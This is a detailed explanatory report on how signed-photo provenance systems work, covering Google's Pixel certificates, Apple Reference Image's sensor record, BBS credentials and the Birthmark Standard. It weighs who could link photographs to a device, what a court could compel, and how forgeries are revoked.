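Lynch and Hanna call it "cryptographically impossible" to link two pictures, because no two share a public key. They are right about the keys. The chip generates each pair at random, so a verifier who has one public key learns nothing about another. A court order or a change in Google's policy could not alter that.

Besides the public key, a certificate's serial number and validity dates can also identify it, according to Paquin. If Google's authority issued 50 certificates to one phone in the same second and recorded that time in all of them, an outsider might guess that they came from the same phone. The phone also signs time-stamps, and if it used one key to do so for all its photos, that key would link them just as a Nikon certificate did. Lynch and Hanna do not explain how Google handles either risk.

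Golaszewski and colleagues altered the location in a signed photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, so an investigator who trusted a Pixel photo's GPS data might draw up a list of phones from the wrong town.

### The part that rests on Google's records

Google's authority signs every certificate, so it could record each one. But Google would need records from two of its own systems to trace a picture to a phone, so recognising the certificate alone would not be enough.

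The C2PA authority would have to keep the requests it receives. Lynch and Hanna say it has a strict policy against logging information, such as internet addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user. The cryptography would work equally well if Google broke this policy. Lynch and Hanna do not say how long the authority keeps the attestation statements that come with the requests.

Those statements could link pictures even without an internet address, because the phone signs each one with an attestation key that has its own certificate. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), a white paper about digital identity cards, explains that Android gives each app on a phone its own attestation key and replaces it every 14 days. Google acknowledges that organisations could link keys that an app created in the same 14-day period. If the camera works the same way as an identity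 app, a photographer who takes 300 pictures in one such period gets 300 unrelated certificates, but the authority could see that the same attestation key was used for all 300 requests. It would know that one phone had made them, though not which phone.

The system that supplies the attestation keys could identify the phone. Each phone has a permanent secret key from the factory, and Google can recognise the matching public key. When the phone needs new attestation keys, it creates them and sends a provisioning server a request signed with its permanent key. The server then certifies the new keys. The request has to reveal the phone's identity because the server could not otherwise distinguish a real phone from a fake one.

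Google used to make a stronger promise about this server. In *Upgrading Android Attestation*, Bires (2022) wrote that Google had divided its servers so that the one checking a phone's permanent key never saw the attestation keys, and that it was therefore "not possible" for Google to match the two.

An early version of Android's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, a technical document for phone makers, describes how the request made this division possible. The phone encrypted its identity and a secret checking code in one section, and put the new attestation keys in another, which it sealed with the code. One part of the server decrypted the first section, confirmed that the phone was genuine and passed the code to a second part. The second part used the code to check the new keys and certified them without learning which phone had sent them. But Google owned both parts, and the document left it to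 the server's designers to prevent abuse.

In Android 14, the request no longer has an encrypted section, and one signed object replaces the earlier chain of steps, according to Android's *Remote Provisioning Changelog*. A later version of Android's *Remote Provisioning HAL* also drops the passage about dividing the server. Google may still separate the work internally, but the request format no longer provides that separation. In its 2026 white paper, Google bases the system's privacy on the server not keeping lasting records of what it signs. That is a weaker assurance than Bires's claim of impossibility, because a company could start keeping records.

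Under Android's older method, privacy depended less on Google's restraint. Google created attestation keys itself and gave each one to a batch of at least 100,000 devices, so an authority that saw a key could not narrow the source to fewer than 100,000 phones, whatever records it kept. But if a key leaked, Google had to revoke it, which could disrupt services for owners who had done nothing wrong. The new system lets Google cut off a single compromised phone, but it requires each phone to identify itself to Google regularly.

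Like the Privacy CA that Direct Anonymous Attestation replaced in security chips, this arrangement relies on a trusted go-between that sees a permanent identity and issues a temporary one. Brecht and colleagues, who designed the certificate system for cars, would give the corresponding jobs to independent organisations, whereas Google does both itself. Google's provisioning system undergoes WebTrust audits, which are outside reviews for certificate authorities, but the white paper does not say whether the auditors check that Google keeps no signing records.

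Paquin is right that Google could link the pictures, although Google may well be describing its actual practice accurately. Lynch and Hanna therefore go too far in promising that Google could not link them. In its white paper, Google mentions a possible remedy for identity apps, in which the phone would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its attestation is genuine without revealing the attestation key, but says this would need considerable research. Paquin has already built prototypes that hide the signer of a picture from the issuer.

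### What Google could give a court

Suppose the insurer has the picture of the crushed door and pictures from six other claims, all signed by Pixels, and persuades a court to order Google to help. If Google has kept no records, it cannot tell whether one phone took all seven pictures. It can only confirm that it issued the seven certificates, which the insurer could already check.

The court might find more evidence in other ways. If the driver backs up photos to a Google account, Google stores the pictures, and a court that already suspects the driver could order Google to hand them over. Police who seized the phone might also find the original photo of the dent. Neither method depends on the certificate or helps the insurer find a suspect it does not already have.

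If a country's law allows it, a court could order Google to start keeping records. Google would then have to save two lists. The provisioning server would record which phone received which attestation key, and the C2PA authority would record which attestation key came with each certificate request. By combining the lists, Google could trace a picture's certificate to a phone.

The order would not help trace the picture of the crushed door if the driver made it in February. Some pictures from early March would also be untraceable, because phones would still be using certificates and attestation keys they had received before the order. If the camera's attestation keys change every 14 days, the records should cover most new certificates by mid-March. A fake that the same driver made in April could probably be traced to the phone.

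| | The public | Google, if it has kept no records | Google, for pictures made after it starts keeping records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these images share a source? | Cannot tell from the keys | Cannot tell from the certificates | Yes |
| Which device made them? | One of many Pixels, before other clues | One of many Pixels, before other clues | Yes |
| Who was using it? | Not from the signature | Not from the signature | Perhaps, from sales or account records |

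A court could also issue a narrower order. If police already knew which phone to track, the provisioning server could check for that phone's permanent key and record only requests from that phone. Other customers' requests would not be recorded, but it would also be easy to track a single journalist.

Owners could not notice either kind of logging, because the phone would send the same requests and receive the same kind of certificates as before. Enhanced Privacy ID and Kohlweiss and Miers's scheme both give people some way to find out about tracing, but Pixel owners can only trust what Google tells them. The phone protects Paquin's photographer well against a hostile government that has only the published pictures, but much less against one that can give Google orders.

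### After somebody exposes a forgery

Research published in 2026 showed that people can make a phone sign false images even when it passes attestation. One-use certificates make the consequences harder to contain.

When Horshack published his AI-generated pug, anyone could have searched for other pictures with the same Nikon certificate. Suppose a compromised Pixel has signed 100 fake pictures and a newspaper exposes one of them. The other 99 have different certificates, so the exposed picture gives readers no reason to suspect them. If Google revokes the exposed picture's certificate, the revocation affects only that picture. Google could find the other 99 through their certificates only if it had kept records that it promises not to keep.

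Google can prevent further fakes if it understands the flaw. The attestation statement shows how recently a phone received security updates, so the authority can refuse certificates to phones that lack the repair. Bires describes a similar rule for attestation keys: Google stops supplying them to phones whose software is compromised. Google doesn't need to identify the forger, and honest owners can get certificates again once they update their phones. Each Nikon camera, by contrast, kept a certificate that it could go on using to sign photos until it reconnected to Nikon's cloud.

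Refusing new certificates doesn't invalidate fakes the phone has already signed. If five million phones each took 1,000 photos a year, Google would issue five billion certificates a year. At 20 bytes per serial number, a list of them would take up 100 gigabytes, far too much for a checking program to download. Google could instead withdraw trust from the authority that issued them, but every honest photo with a certificate from that authority would also fail, much as happened with Nikon's withdrawal. Lynch and Hanna don't describe anything like the secret seeds that keep the revocation list for cars short. A seed that identified all of a phone's certificates would also give Google a simple way to link that phone's photos.

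### Linking photographs by sensor noise

Investigators can sometimes link real photographs without using the signature. Tiny manufacturing differences make the pixels in a camera's sensor respond slightly differently to light, so each sensor leaves a faint, fixed pattern in the pictures it takes.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels on a camera's sensor photograph an evenly lit wall. Each should record a brightness of 100, but they record 101, 99, 99 and 101. An examiner subtracts the expected values and gets +1, −1, −1 and +1. To compare this with another picture, the examiner multiplies the two sets of differences pixel by pixel and adds the results. If the other picture has the same pattern, the total is 4. If its pattern is +1, +1, −1 and −1, the total is 0. In practice, the pattern is much fainter than the other noise in a picture, so examiners average many photographs from a camera and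 compare millions of pixels.

The method is less dependable on recent phones than on older cameras. A phone often combines several exposures, then smooths and sharpens the result, which can weaken the sensor's pattern. This processing can also leave similar traces in pictures from different phones of the same model, and forensic researchers have found false matches between such phones. Pixel photos go through this kind of processing, which IPTC calls "computational capture." A court would need error rates for the particular phone model, since good results from an older camera would be weak evidence that the method works on a Pixel.

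Even a small error rate matters when an insurer searches many claims. If the test wrongly matched one unrelated picture in 1,000, a search of 10,000 honest claims would produce about ten false matches. An examiner comparing one disputed picture with a seized phone would have much less reason to worry about chance matches.

Sensor noise also weakens Google's privacy promise. Lynch and Hanna give the example of an adversary who links a photo someone posts under their real name to one they post anonymously. One-use certificates prevent anyone from linking the two photos by their keys, but a government with enough of the person's named photos might still link them by their sensor noise.

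This kind of matching can't trace a wholly AI-generated image to a camera, because no sensor recorded the scene. In the driver's picture, the AI tool generated the crushed door, so that part has no genuine sensor pattern, but the rest of the car may still carry the pattern of the phone that photographed it.

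## Apple Reference Image and its private record of sensors

In September 2026 Apple launched Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. It produces a signed picture of what the camera's sensor captured, before any editing. The signature reveals nothing about which iPhone took the picture, but Apple keeps a private list that matches each picture to a sensor so that it can revoke false pictures later. Google promises not to keep such records for Pixel photos, and it could trace a photo only if it started keeping them.

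In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) compares the reference image to a film negative. The owner still gets an ordinary photo to edit, and the Photos app can show the two side by side. Other companies' apps can display reference images too. Regulatory requirements kept the feature from launching in China, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). In the European Union, people could develop and view reference images at launch but not take them.

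### How a photograph becomes a reference image

A camera sensor's raw output is not yet a viewable picture, so most systems sign the photo after the phone's software has processed it. In a technical paper, Apple (2026) objects that anyone who controls that software can change the picture before the phone signs it. Apple therefore has the sensor sign the raw data and leaves the processing to its own servers. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, gives further details. Together, the paper and Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describe these steps:

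1. In the factory, each sensor generates its own pair of keys. The private key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public key.
2. When the owner selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its built-in software from altering the pixels. It signs the raw pixels immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives them.
3. The Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security chip, signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom.
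4. The phone adds two time-stamps from Apple, one from before the photo and one from after it. The signed bundle stays on the phone as a "digital negative".
5. If the owner chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple says it built so that even Apple cannot see the data they process.
6. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together. They then do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable.
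7. Apple's signing service signs the result with Apple's own signature, which is the same for all users.

The processing in step 6 includes working out the full colour of each pixel, adjusting the brightness and compressing the file. According to Apple's paper, quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), outside experts can examine the software to confirm that it doesn't alter the scene.

The phone requests a time-stamp about every 15 minutes and keeps only the latest one, which serves as the first time-stamp for a photo. If the phone receives one at 2.02 in the afternoon, the owner takes a photo at 2.10, and the second time-stamp arrives at 2.11, the photo must date from those nine minutes, whatever the phone's clock says. If the phone lost its connection after the photo and got the second time-stamp at nine the next morning, the range would be almost 19 hours. That range could still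 refute a claim that the photo was a year old, but it would not show whether the driver photographed the car before or after a crash that evening.

### How a false picture could get the signature

The feature certifies real photographs. If the driver had photographed the dented door in Reference mode and then used AI to make it look crushed, the reference image would still show only a dent. An insurer who obtained that image could settle the matter at once. But the driver could say that the phone was not in Reference mode, and the insurer would have no reason to doubt this, because the mode is optional and only two new phones have it.

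For tracing, the relevant misuse is a false picture that gets Apple's signature. The simplest kind needs no technical attack, because the feature cannot determine whether somebody staged a scene or presented it misleadingly (iClarified, 2026). According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers discussing the design online also raised the possibility of photographing a screen. The sensor would then accurately record light from a display. An insurer might trust a false picture of a crushed door more if it were signed.

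A technical attack would have to get past the sensor or Apple's servers. Horshack's Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken. Apple's sensor signs pixels as it captures them, which should prevent a similar attack. Even the owner of a jailbroken phone should not be able to feed the sensor an AI-generated picture. Apple still plans for failures, and Tsai quotes it as conceding that "no security system is perfect". The company can revoke a single picture, but it needs the private record to revoke every picture from one sensor.

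### What outsiders and Apple can link

Apple promises in its paper that an outside observer cannot tell whether two reference images came from the same device. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. A reader, Chris Boyle, replied that Apple's paper seems to state the opposite. Boyle is right about outsiders, and only Apple can link the images, because its revocation service must keep a private record of photo identifiers and their associated sensors, as Apple explains in a passage Schneier quotes.

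| | The public | Apple | A court that can compel Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these images share a source? | Cannot tell from the signatures | Yes, from its record | Yes, if Apple still has the record |
| Which device made them? | One of many iPhones, before other clues | The record gives the sensor, and factory data probably gives the phone | The same, if Apple still has both |
| Who was using it? | Not from the signature | Perhaps, from sales or account records | Perhaps, from those records and other evidence |

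Apple says it cannot see the pixels. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) summarises a privacy notice in a test version of the iPhone's software. According to the notice, the phone sends the raw image, the sensor's signatures, the time range and the sensor's unique hardware identifiers to Private Cloud Compute. Apple itself receives sensor data, a hash and the results of the check, but not the raw image. The company could therefore know that one sensor had made 300 reference images without knowing whether they showed car doors or protests. If someone gave Apple a published picture with its identifier, Apple could connect that picture to the sensor that made it.

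For the public, the anonymity set may be small while few people use the feature. Suppose ten million people own one of the two phones and one in 100 uses Reference mode. That leaves 100,000 possible sources. If the scene shows which town it is, and one in 50,000 of those phones was there at the time, only two remain:

10,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/50,000 = 2

The same reasoning left 50 with ordinary phone photos, because it started from a much more common model. Few outsiders could find out who uses Reference mode, but a photographer's colleagues might know. Gregory approves of Apple's decision not to rely on location data for verification, although a recognisable street can still reveal where a photo was taken.

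The time-stamps could also link pictures. A phone keeps its latest time-stamp until the next one arrives, so two photos taken a minute apart will usually have the same first time-stamp. If the finished pictures reproduced it exactly, an outsider could match them. Apple can therefore keep its promise only if the servers remove the time-stamp or make it less precise. Sensor noise is harder to remove. A reference image goes through less processing than a normal phone photo, so it may preserve more of the sensor's faint pattern. That may make the image easier to match for an examiner who already has other pictures from the phone.

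### What an undeveloped negative reveals

This protection applies to the finished picture, but the negative contains signatures from a particular sensor and phone. On its support page, which a reader quotes below Schneier's post, Apple warns that a Reference mode photo shared before development may include sensitive information about the device, "such as the serial number". The photo may also include the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. Someone who zoomed in on a police officer to keep a friend out of the picture could still share the friend's face.

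A serial number reveals much more than an anonymous certificate. Anyone who receives two negatives can use it to link them, and police could take it to Apple or to a shop that keeps sales records. Whether the recipient gets the serial number depends on how the owner shares the photo. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came*, sending "All Photos Data" may include hardware identifiers and uncropped footage. "Transfer with Provenance", a setting for copying photos to a computer by cable, can also include this data for photos that the owner has not yet developed.

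If Paquin's photographer under a hostile government sends the negative to a newspaper, the file may identify the phone to the newspaper and to anyone who intercepts it. Developing the negative first hides the phone from them but adds an entry to Apple's record. A negative that stays on the phone should have no entry, because the servers assign the identifier during development.

### How the record compares with an opener

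Like the opener of a group signature, Apple can find the source of a picture that looks anonymous to everyone else. Every group signature contains the signer's encrypted identity, so the opener can trace old pictures for as long as the opener's key exists. A reference image's signature doesn't contain an encrypted identity. If Apple deleted a picture's entry from its record, it could no longer use the record to trace that picture, even under a later court order.

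While the entries exist, searching them is easier than opening signatures. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 claims with reference images and persuades a court to order a comparison. An opener would have to open 10,000 signatures one at a time. Apple could look up the 10,000 identifiers and sort them by sensor to see whether one phone supplied the pictures in seven claims. Apple could do this for pictures from before the order, whereas Google would have to start logging and wait for the driver's next fake.

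Apple can also search from a sensor to all its pictures, because it has to list them when it revokes the sensor. This is more dangerous than searching from a picture to its sensor. A court order about one picture of a crushed door could produce the identifiers of 340 other pictures from the same phone. The identifiers would not show what was in the pictures, but investigators could compare them with those of reference images that newspapers had published. If one matched an image of police violence, an insurance case would have exposed the image's source. A court could prevent this by asking only about the seven disputed pictures.

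Apple's record is weaker evidence than an opener's answer. Some schemes make the opener prove its answer, but an entry in the record is only Apple's claim that a picture came from a sensor. The negative would be much stronger evidence because it carries the sensor's own signature, but Gregory explains that the phone moves it to the deleted photos after development and erases it 30 days later unless the owner restores it. Police who seized the phone within those 30 days might still find it.

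Tracing a sensor to a person would also take several steps. Apple could probably find the phone using the factory data that its servers use to check whether a sensor and a phone belong together. Investigators would then need sales or account records, as with any traced phone. A repair that replaces the camera might complicate the search, because the phone's pictures would appear in the record under two sensors.

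### What Apple has published about the record

Apple has published very little about how it runs the record. In the passage Schneier quotes, the company says that the revocation service cannot see the images and that the public cannot consult the record. It says that even Apple cannot see the images. It does not say that Apple cannot see the record, and could hardly do so, since the revocation service has to use it.

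Only a general rule on retention seems to be available. Apple says in *Privacy Governance* that it keeps data only for as long as necessary for the purpose of collection, or as the law requires. For this record, that could be a very long time. A false picture can circulate for decades, and Gregory reports that Apple designed its signature to stay secure for decades. As long as Apple wants to be able to revoke a picture, it has a reason to keep the entry.

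Apple does not appear to have published how long it keeps the record, who inside the company may search it, or how it would respond to a court order for it. It also does not appear to have said whether it would tell the phone's owner about such an order, or whether it would count these requests separately in public statistics. Apple's governance page mentions a Head of Privacy and Law Enforcement Compliance, who reports to the company's chief lawyer and would presumably have a say in these decisions.

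These gaps matter because owners could not detect a search. Apple also runs every part of the system itself, whereas the designers of the certificate system for cars wanted independent organisations to hold the linking data. InfoQ reports that developers similarly objected that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple may well guard the record carefully, but a photographer whose own government can give Apple orders still needs to know how long the entries last and who can demand them, which Apple's general rule does not specify.

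### Scoring sensors for fraud

Apple also checks sensor data without waiting for complaints. Gregory describes a second check, in which an AI model scores whether the raw data have the physical characteristics Apple expects from its sensors. Apple also keeps a running score for each camera. If a series of photos differs enough from what a genuine sensor should produce, Apple can revoke every image from that sensor. According to the privacy notice, it can also refuse to authenticate new ones.

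Apple can keep a running score for a sensor only if it links the sensor's pictures as they come in. It therefore keeps this record routinely, and honest owners' pictures count toward their sensors' scores too. This gives Apple a chance to catch a compromised sensor before a newspaper exposes one of its fakes. Google cannot do the same for Pixels without linking their certificates.

A score, unlike a signature, can be wrong about a legitimate camera. If the model wrongly rejected one sensor in 100,000, and ten million phones used the feature, 100 owners would lose authentication for all their pictures. The real rate may be far lower, but outsiders cannot calculate it because Apple keeps the model's workings private. Gregory thinks the secrecy is defensible, since publishing the model would help people attack it. Gregory also wants to know whether the analysis checks for photographs of screens,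 which Apple's paper does not specify. Makers of specialist camera apps for journalists and activists have checked for these for some time.

Gregory, who has spent more than a decade asking for such cameras and has worked on C2PA's study of possible harms, judges Apple's method favourably overall. Gregory calls it the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality, and praises it for separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity and for its ability to respond when authentication fails. The last two strengths are in tension, because Apple can respond to a compromised sensor only if it knows which sensor took each picture.

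### Revocation and the journalist

If a compromised iPhone produces 100 false reference images and a newspaper exposes one, Apple looks up that image's identifier, finds the sensor and adds all 100 identifiers to a revocation list. Viewers' devices keep a copy of the list and check pictures against it locally, so Apple doesn't learn which pictures people are viewing. This avoids the privacy problem of the online queries that C2PA allows. The list should also stay manageable. An identifier of this type normally takes 16 bytes, so revoking 1,000 sensors with 1,000 pictures each would add about 16 megabytes.

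In a sentence Boyle quotes, Apple says it can revoke a compromised device's images without revealing which ones came from the same sensor. But if 100 identifiers were added to the revocation list at once, someone who compared it with the previous version might guess that they shared a source. Whether Apple can keep its promise therefore depends on how it publishes updates to the list. This privacy matters to an honest owner whose phone someone else compromised, because the list would include the owner's real photographs along with the fakes.

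Another of Schneier's readers, who posts as Grumpy Old Coot, worries that someone could use revocation to make evidence disappear. An adversary might compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple would revoke everything the journalist had photographed with it, or a government could press Apple to falsely declare the phone compromised. These scenarios are hypothetical, but nothing in the published design rules them out. Outsiders could not check Apple's reasons, because both the scoring model and the record are private.

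The time-stamps could limit the damage. If somebody compromised the phone in June, a picture whose second time-stamp is from May must be older than the attack, and Apple could spare it because it can revoke pictures individually. Apple does not appear to have said whether it would do so, or how a photographer could appeal. The journalist could discover the revocation, since any device with the current list would stop treating the pictures as authenticated. A newspaper that had kept copies of the negatives could then ask independent experts to examine the raw data, although those files might also reveal the phone's serial number.

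## Proposals that hide the signer from the issuer too

A court could demand Apple's record of sensors, or order Google to start recording Pixel certificates. Some researchers want systems in which the issuer cannot recognise a signature even from a device it certified, so that it has nothing useful to hand over. In March 2026, Paquin built two prototypes that work this way, and other researchers have proposed related designs.

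### Paquin's four strategies

Paquin compares four ways to protect a signer. In the simplest, signers make their own certificates and publish them where verifiers can find them, such as on a personal website. This suits an artist who works under a pseudonym, but no outside body vouches for the signer. One-use certificates, like the Pixel's, stop verifiers from linking a signer's pictures, but the issuer can still link them. Paquin's prototypes implement the other two strategies.

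| Strategy | Can verifiers link two pictures? | Can the issuer recognise the signer? | Does the C2PA standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS credential | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly |

The last entry is "partly" because a camera can sign the original picture in the standard way, but current checking tools cannot process the anonymous version.

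### How a BBS credential works

BBS takes its name from Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, whose 2004 group signature scheme contained an early version of it. In that scheme, the signer encrypted part of its certificate for the opener. A BBS credential leaves out this encryption, so no key exists that could reveal the signer. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) is a draft internet standard for the method.

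Suppose a news agency gives a photographer a credential that certifies two facts, the agency's name and the photographer's name. The agency turns the facts into numbers, say 4 and 9, and combines them using public elements g, h1 and h2. If h1 = g^2 and h2 = g^3, the result is

M = g × h1^4 × h2^9 = g^(1 + 8 + 27) = g^36

The agency then uses its secret number γ and a random number x to compute

A = M^(1/(γ + x))

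This is the formula from the 2004 scheme with M in place of g, and *VeilFL* (2026) uses the same short form. If M = g^36, and γ = 7 and x = 5 as in the earlier example, then A = g^(36/12) = g^3. A credential with 20 facts would also need only one signature.

To sign a picture, the photographer's phone disguises A. The steps, slightly simplified, are:

1. The phone picks a random number r and computes A′ = A^r and B′ = M^r / A′^x. If r = 2, these are g^6 and g^42.
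2. The verifier uses the agency's public key to check that B′ equals A′ raised to the power γ. Here 6 × 7 = 42, so the check succeeds.
3. The phone reveals the agency's name and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the hidden numbers, including the photographer's name, that connect B′ to a valid credential.

The phone chooses which facts to reveal. Cryptographers call this selective disclosure. The phone can also tie a message to the proof, so that the proof fails if anyone changes the message. In Paquin's prototype, a demonstration issuer signs a toy credential, and the holder ties each proof to the hash of an image. By the draft's formula, a proof that hides one fact is 304 bytes.

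Knowing that it gave this photographer g^3 doesn't help the agency recognise g^6. A colleague whose credential contained g^4 could have produced g^6 by picking r = 52, since 4 × 52 = 208 = 2 × 101 + 6. Every credential that contains the revealed facts fits the signature equally well. Looker and colleagues point out that the signer would stay hidden even from someone with a large quantum computer, although that person could use it to forge new credentials. The 2004 scheme does not protect the signer's anonymity against quantum computers.

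The revealed facts can still narrow the anonymity set. If the agency has 800 photographers and the credential also reveals the country where the signer works, the set might shrink to 12.

### Why cameras do not use BBS yet

C2PA requires an ordinary certificate for the main signature on every record. Paquin's *C2PA Signer Privacy* explains that a photographer could add an anonymous credential as a separate statement of identity, but the issuer could still recognise the certificate used for the main signature. To hide the signer from the issuer, C2PA would have to accept a BBS credential for the main signature.

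Issuers would also have to replace much of their software, and Paquin (2024) doubted that they would welcome this while already preparing for quantum computers. The standards are unfinished too. In August 2026, *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (2026) still listed the January version of the internet draft as work in progress. W3C (2026), the web's main standards body, published a draft format for BBS credentials in April.

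### What a court could get from a BBS issuer

Suppose a phone maker issued BBS credentials to ten million phones, and the driver's phone signed the picture of the crushed door and one picture in each of six other claims. Neither the insurer nor the phone maker could link the seven pictures by their signatures. A court could obtain the list of ten million credentials, but the list would not show which one made any of the signatures. An order to start keeping records would eventually let Google trace new Pixel photos, but it would not let this phone maker trace any. Police who seized the phone could not match its credential to a picture either, though they might find the picture in the phone's memory.

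An issuer under pressure has one way to mark people in advance. It can put identifying information in the header, a short text that the holder must reveal with every proof. Looker and colleagues tell issuers not to do this. If a government forced the agency to give one photographer a unique header, anyone could link that photographer's later pictures. The photographer could read the header, but might not realise it was unique.

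Revocation is harder than with certificates, because a BBS proof contains no serial number to look up in a list. In one published alternative, called an accumulator, the issuer condenses all the valid credentials into one short value, and each holder proves that theirs is included without revealing which it is. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025) cites an accumulator from 2002 and a 2007 scheme for blocking misbehaving users without a trusted third party. Paquin's description of the prototype includes no revocation method.

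Anyone who copies a BBS credential can sign with it, which makes theft a particular danger. An older IETF draft lists phishing and leaks from the issuer's logs among the ways a credential could be stolen. In a later draft, Kalos describes a remedy called blind signing, in which the credential also covers a secret number that the issuer never sees. A thief would then need both the credential and the secret. If the thief had both, nobody could tell the thief's pictures from the owner's.

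### Converting an ordinary signed photograph

Paquin's other prototype works with existing certificates. The camera signs a picture in the usual way, and software later makes an anonymous copy, replacing the certificate with a zero-knowledge proof.

The proof shows that the picture is unchanged and that it was signed with a valid certificate from a trusted issuer. It hides the certificate's serial number, public key, issuer's signature and validity dates, because any of these could identify the certificate. Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems* describes software that similarly hides the exact expiry date of an identity credential. The anonymous copy of the picture can name the issuer or show only that the issuer belongs to a trusted group.

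This method needs no new cameras or certificates, so it could reach photographers sooner than BBS. Tools that check signatures would need an update, because the prototype uses a non-standard signature type. Paquin gives no proof times for it.

The original file can still lead back to the signer. Suppose the newspaper in Paquin's example publishes an anonymous version of its confidential source's video. Readers can't identify the source's device from the published copy, and the issuer can't recognise the certificate. But the newspaper still has the original, and a court or a thief who obtained it could take its certificate to the issuer to identify the source.

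If the driver submits an anonymous copy of the image of the crushed door, the insurer can ask for the original signed file if it still exists. Debevoise already suggests that insurers request native files. An honest claimant would usually have little reason to refuse.

Revocation works only if it happens before someone makes the anonymous copy, because the proof shows that the certificate was valid at that time. If the issuer revokes the certificate a week later, a checking tool can reject the original but cannot recognise the copy. *zk-X509* (2026), a design for proving identity on blockchains, has the holder also prove that the certificate's hidden serial number is not on the revocation list, but this covers only the list as it stood on the day of the proof. The design also makes the certificate's expiry time public, which Microsoft's software hides.

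### Hiding a location but proving the country

Even when a signature is anonymous, the signed record can identify the photographer. C2PA lets an editor remove a location from the record, but readers then lose evidence of where the photo was taken. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes replacing the exact location with a proof that it was within a certain distance of a public point, such as within 300 kilometres of a capital city.

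They applied the same method to two other kinds of hidden data. One is a numerical description of a person's face, so that someone could check whether an image shows a registered person without seeing the registered description. The other is a visual fingerprint of a picture. If a watermark leads to a stored record, the fingerprint helps confirm that nobody has moved the watermark from a different picture.

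| What the proof shows | Proofs timed | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The location is near a public point | One for each of 100 randomly generated records | 0.64 seconds on average | 0.22 seconds |
| A face resembles a registered one | Five for each of five face-recognition models | About 6.7 seconds | About 0.3 seconds |
| A picture resembles a stored fingerprint | Ten for each of four fingerprinting methods | 2.3 to 6.3 seconds | About 0.3 seconds |

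Each proof is 768 bytes, and Awan and Collomosse ran the tests on a laptop. The location proof uses an approximate distance formula. In 20,000 random pairs of places, 99% of the errors were below 36 metres at city scale and below 1.1 kilometres at country scale.

The accuracy of the other two uses depends heavily on the recognition software. On 6,000 pairs of face photos, the models' error rates ranged from 1.2% to 10.2%. The researchers tested the fingerprints on 2,000 simulated watermark transplants, using 1,000 images. The best method caught all of them and the worst caught only 21%. The researchers set the threshold loosely enough to accept every harmless edit in the test, so the results don't show how often the check would reject legitimate copies outside the test.

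Soft redaction does not hide the signer, because the camera's certificate stays in the record. An issuer can recognise the certificate and revoke it as usual. The hash of the removed location also stays in the signed claim, so an investigator who found the original file could confirm that its location belonged to the published picture.

Awan and Collomosse acknowledge that repeated questions could expose a location. If a service proved any distance on request, and each answer halved the possible area, 20 answers would narrow the location from a country of 500,000 square kilometres to an area of about half a square kilometre.

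They also say that the remaining hash ties the proof to the location the camera signed. However, their formal definition does not require the proof to check the hidden location against that hash, and the location test is far too small a calculation to include a standard hash function. Without that check, a verifier has to trust that whoever made the proof used the location the camera signed, so an insurer could not rely on such a proof to establish where a crash happened.

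### The Birthmark Standard

Ryan (2026), in *The Birthmark Standard*, considers zero-knowledge proofs too demanding for cameras and proposes to divide the records among several organisations instead. The system would work like this:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer measures the small differences between the sensor's pixels. A hash of the measurements becomes the camera's fingerprint.
2. When the camera takes a picture, it hashes the pixels and encrypts its fingerprint with a key from a table. More than 1,000 cameras share each key.
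3. The camera sends the picture's hash and the encrypted fingerprint to two servers run by separate organisations. The servers cannot decrypt the fingerprint, so they forward it to the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer decrypts the fingerprint, checks that it belongs to a genuine camera and signs an approval.
5. The servers add the picture's hash to a blockchain, a shared public register that journalism and press-freedom groups would run.

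The shared keys hide the camera from the servers but not from the manufacturer, which sees a unique fingerprint. Ryan's safeguard is that the manufacturer should not know which picture it is approving. To trace a published picture, an investigator would need the servers' logs, the manufacturer's approval logs, and factory records that match fingerprints to serial numbers. Ryan treats obtaining these as three separate break-ins, but a court with authority over all the organisations could order them to produce any records they had kept.

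The manufacturer may not need the servers' logs to connect cameras to pictures. According to the specification, it also receives and signs a hash of the whole record that will go on the blockchain. Since those records are public, the manufacturer could hash each one and look for a match. Ryan used a program called ProVerif to prove that the manufacturer cannot make this connection, but the model leaves out the hash, so the proof does not cover the system as specified.

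If somebody extracts a camera's secrets, the manufacturer can block its fingerprint and replace any compromised shared keys. This stops future approvals, but the camera's old entries remain because the register is permanent. To identify the fingerprint behind a known fake, the manufacturer would first have to connect the picture to an approval.

The register contains no pictures, so the originals stay with the photographers. Anyone can hash a picture and look it up, even if a website has stripped its Content Credentials. Ryan also says this works after compression, but compression usually changes some pixels and therefore the hash, so a recompressed copy on social media would not match unless somebody had registered it too.

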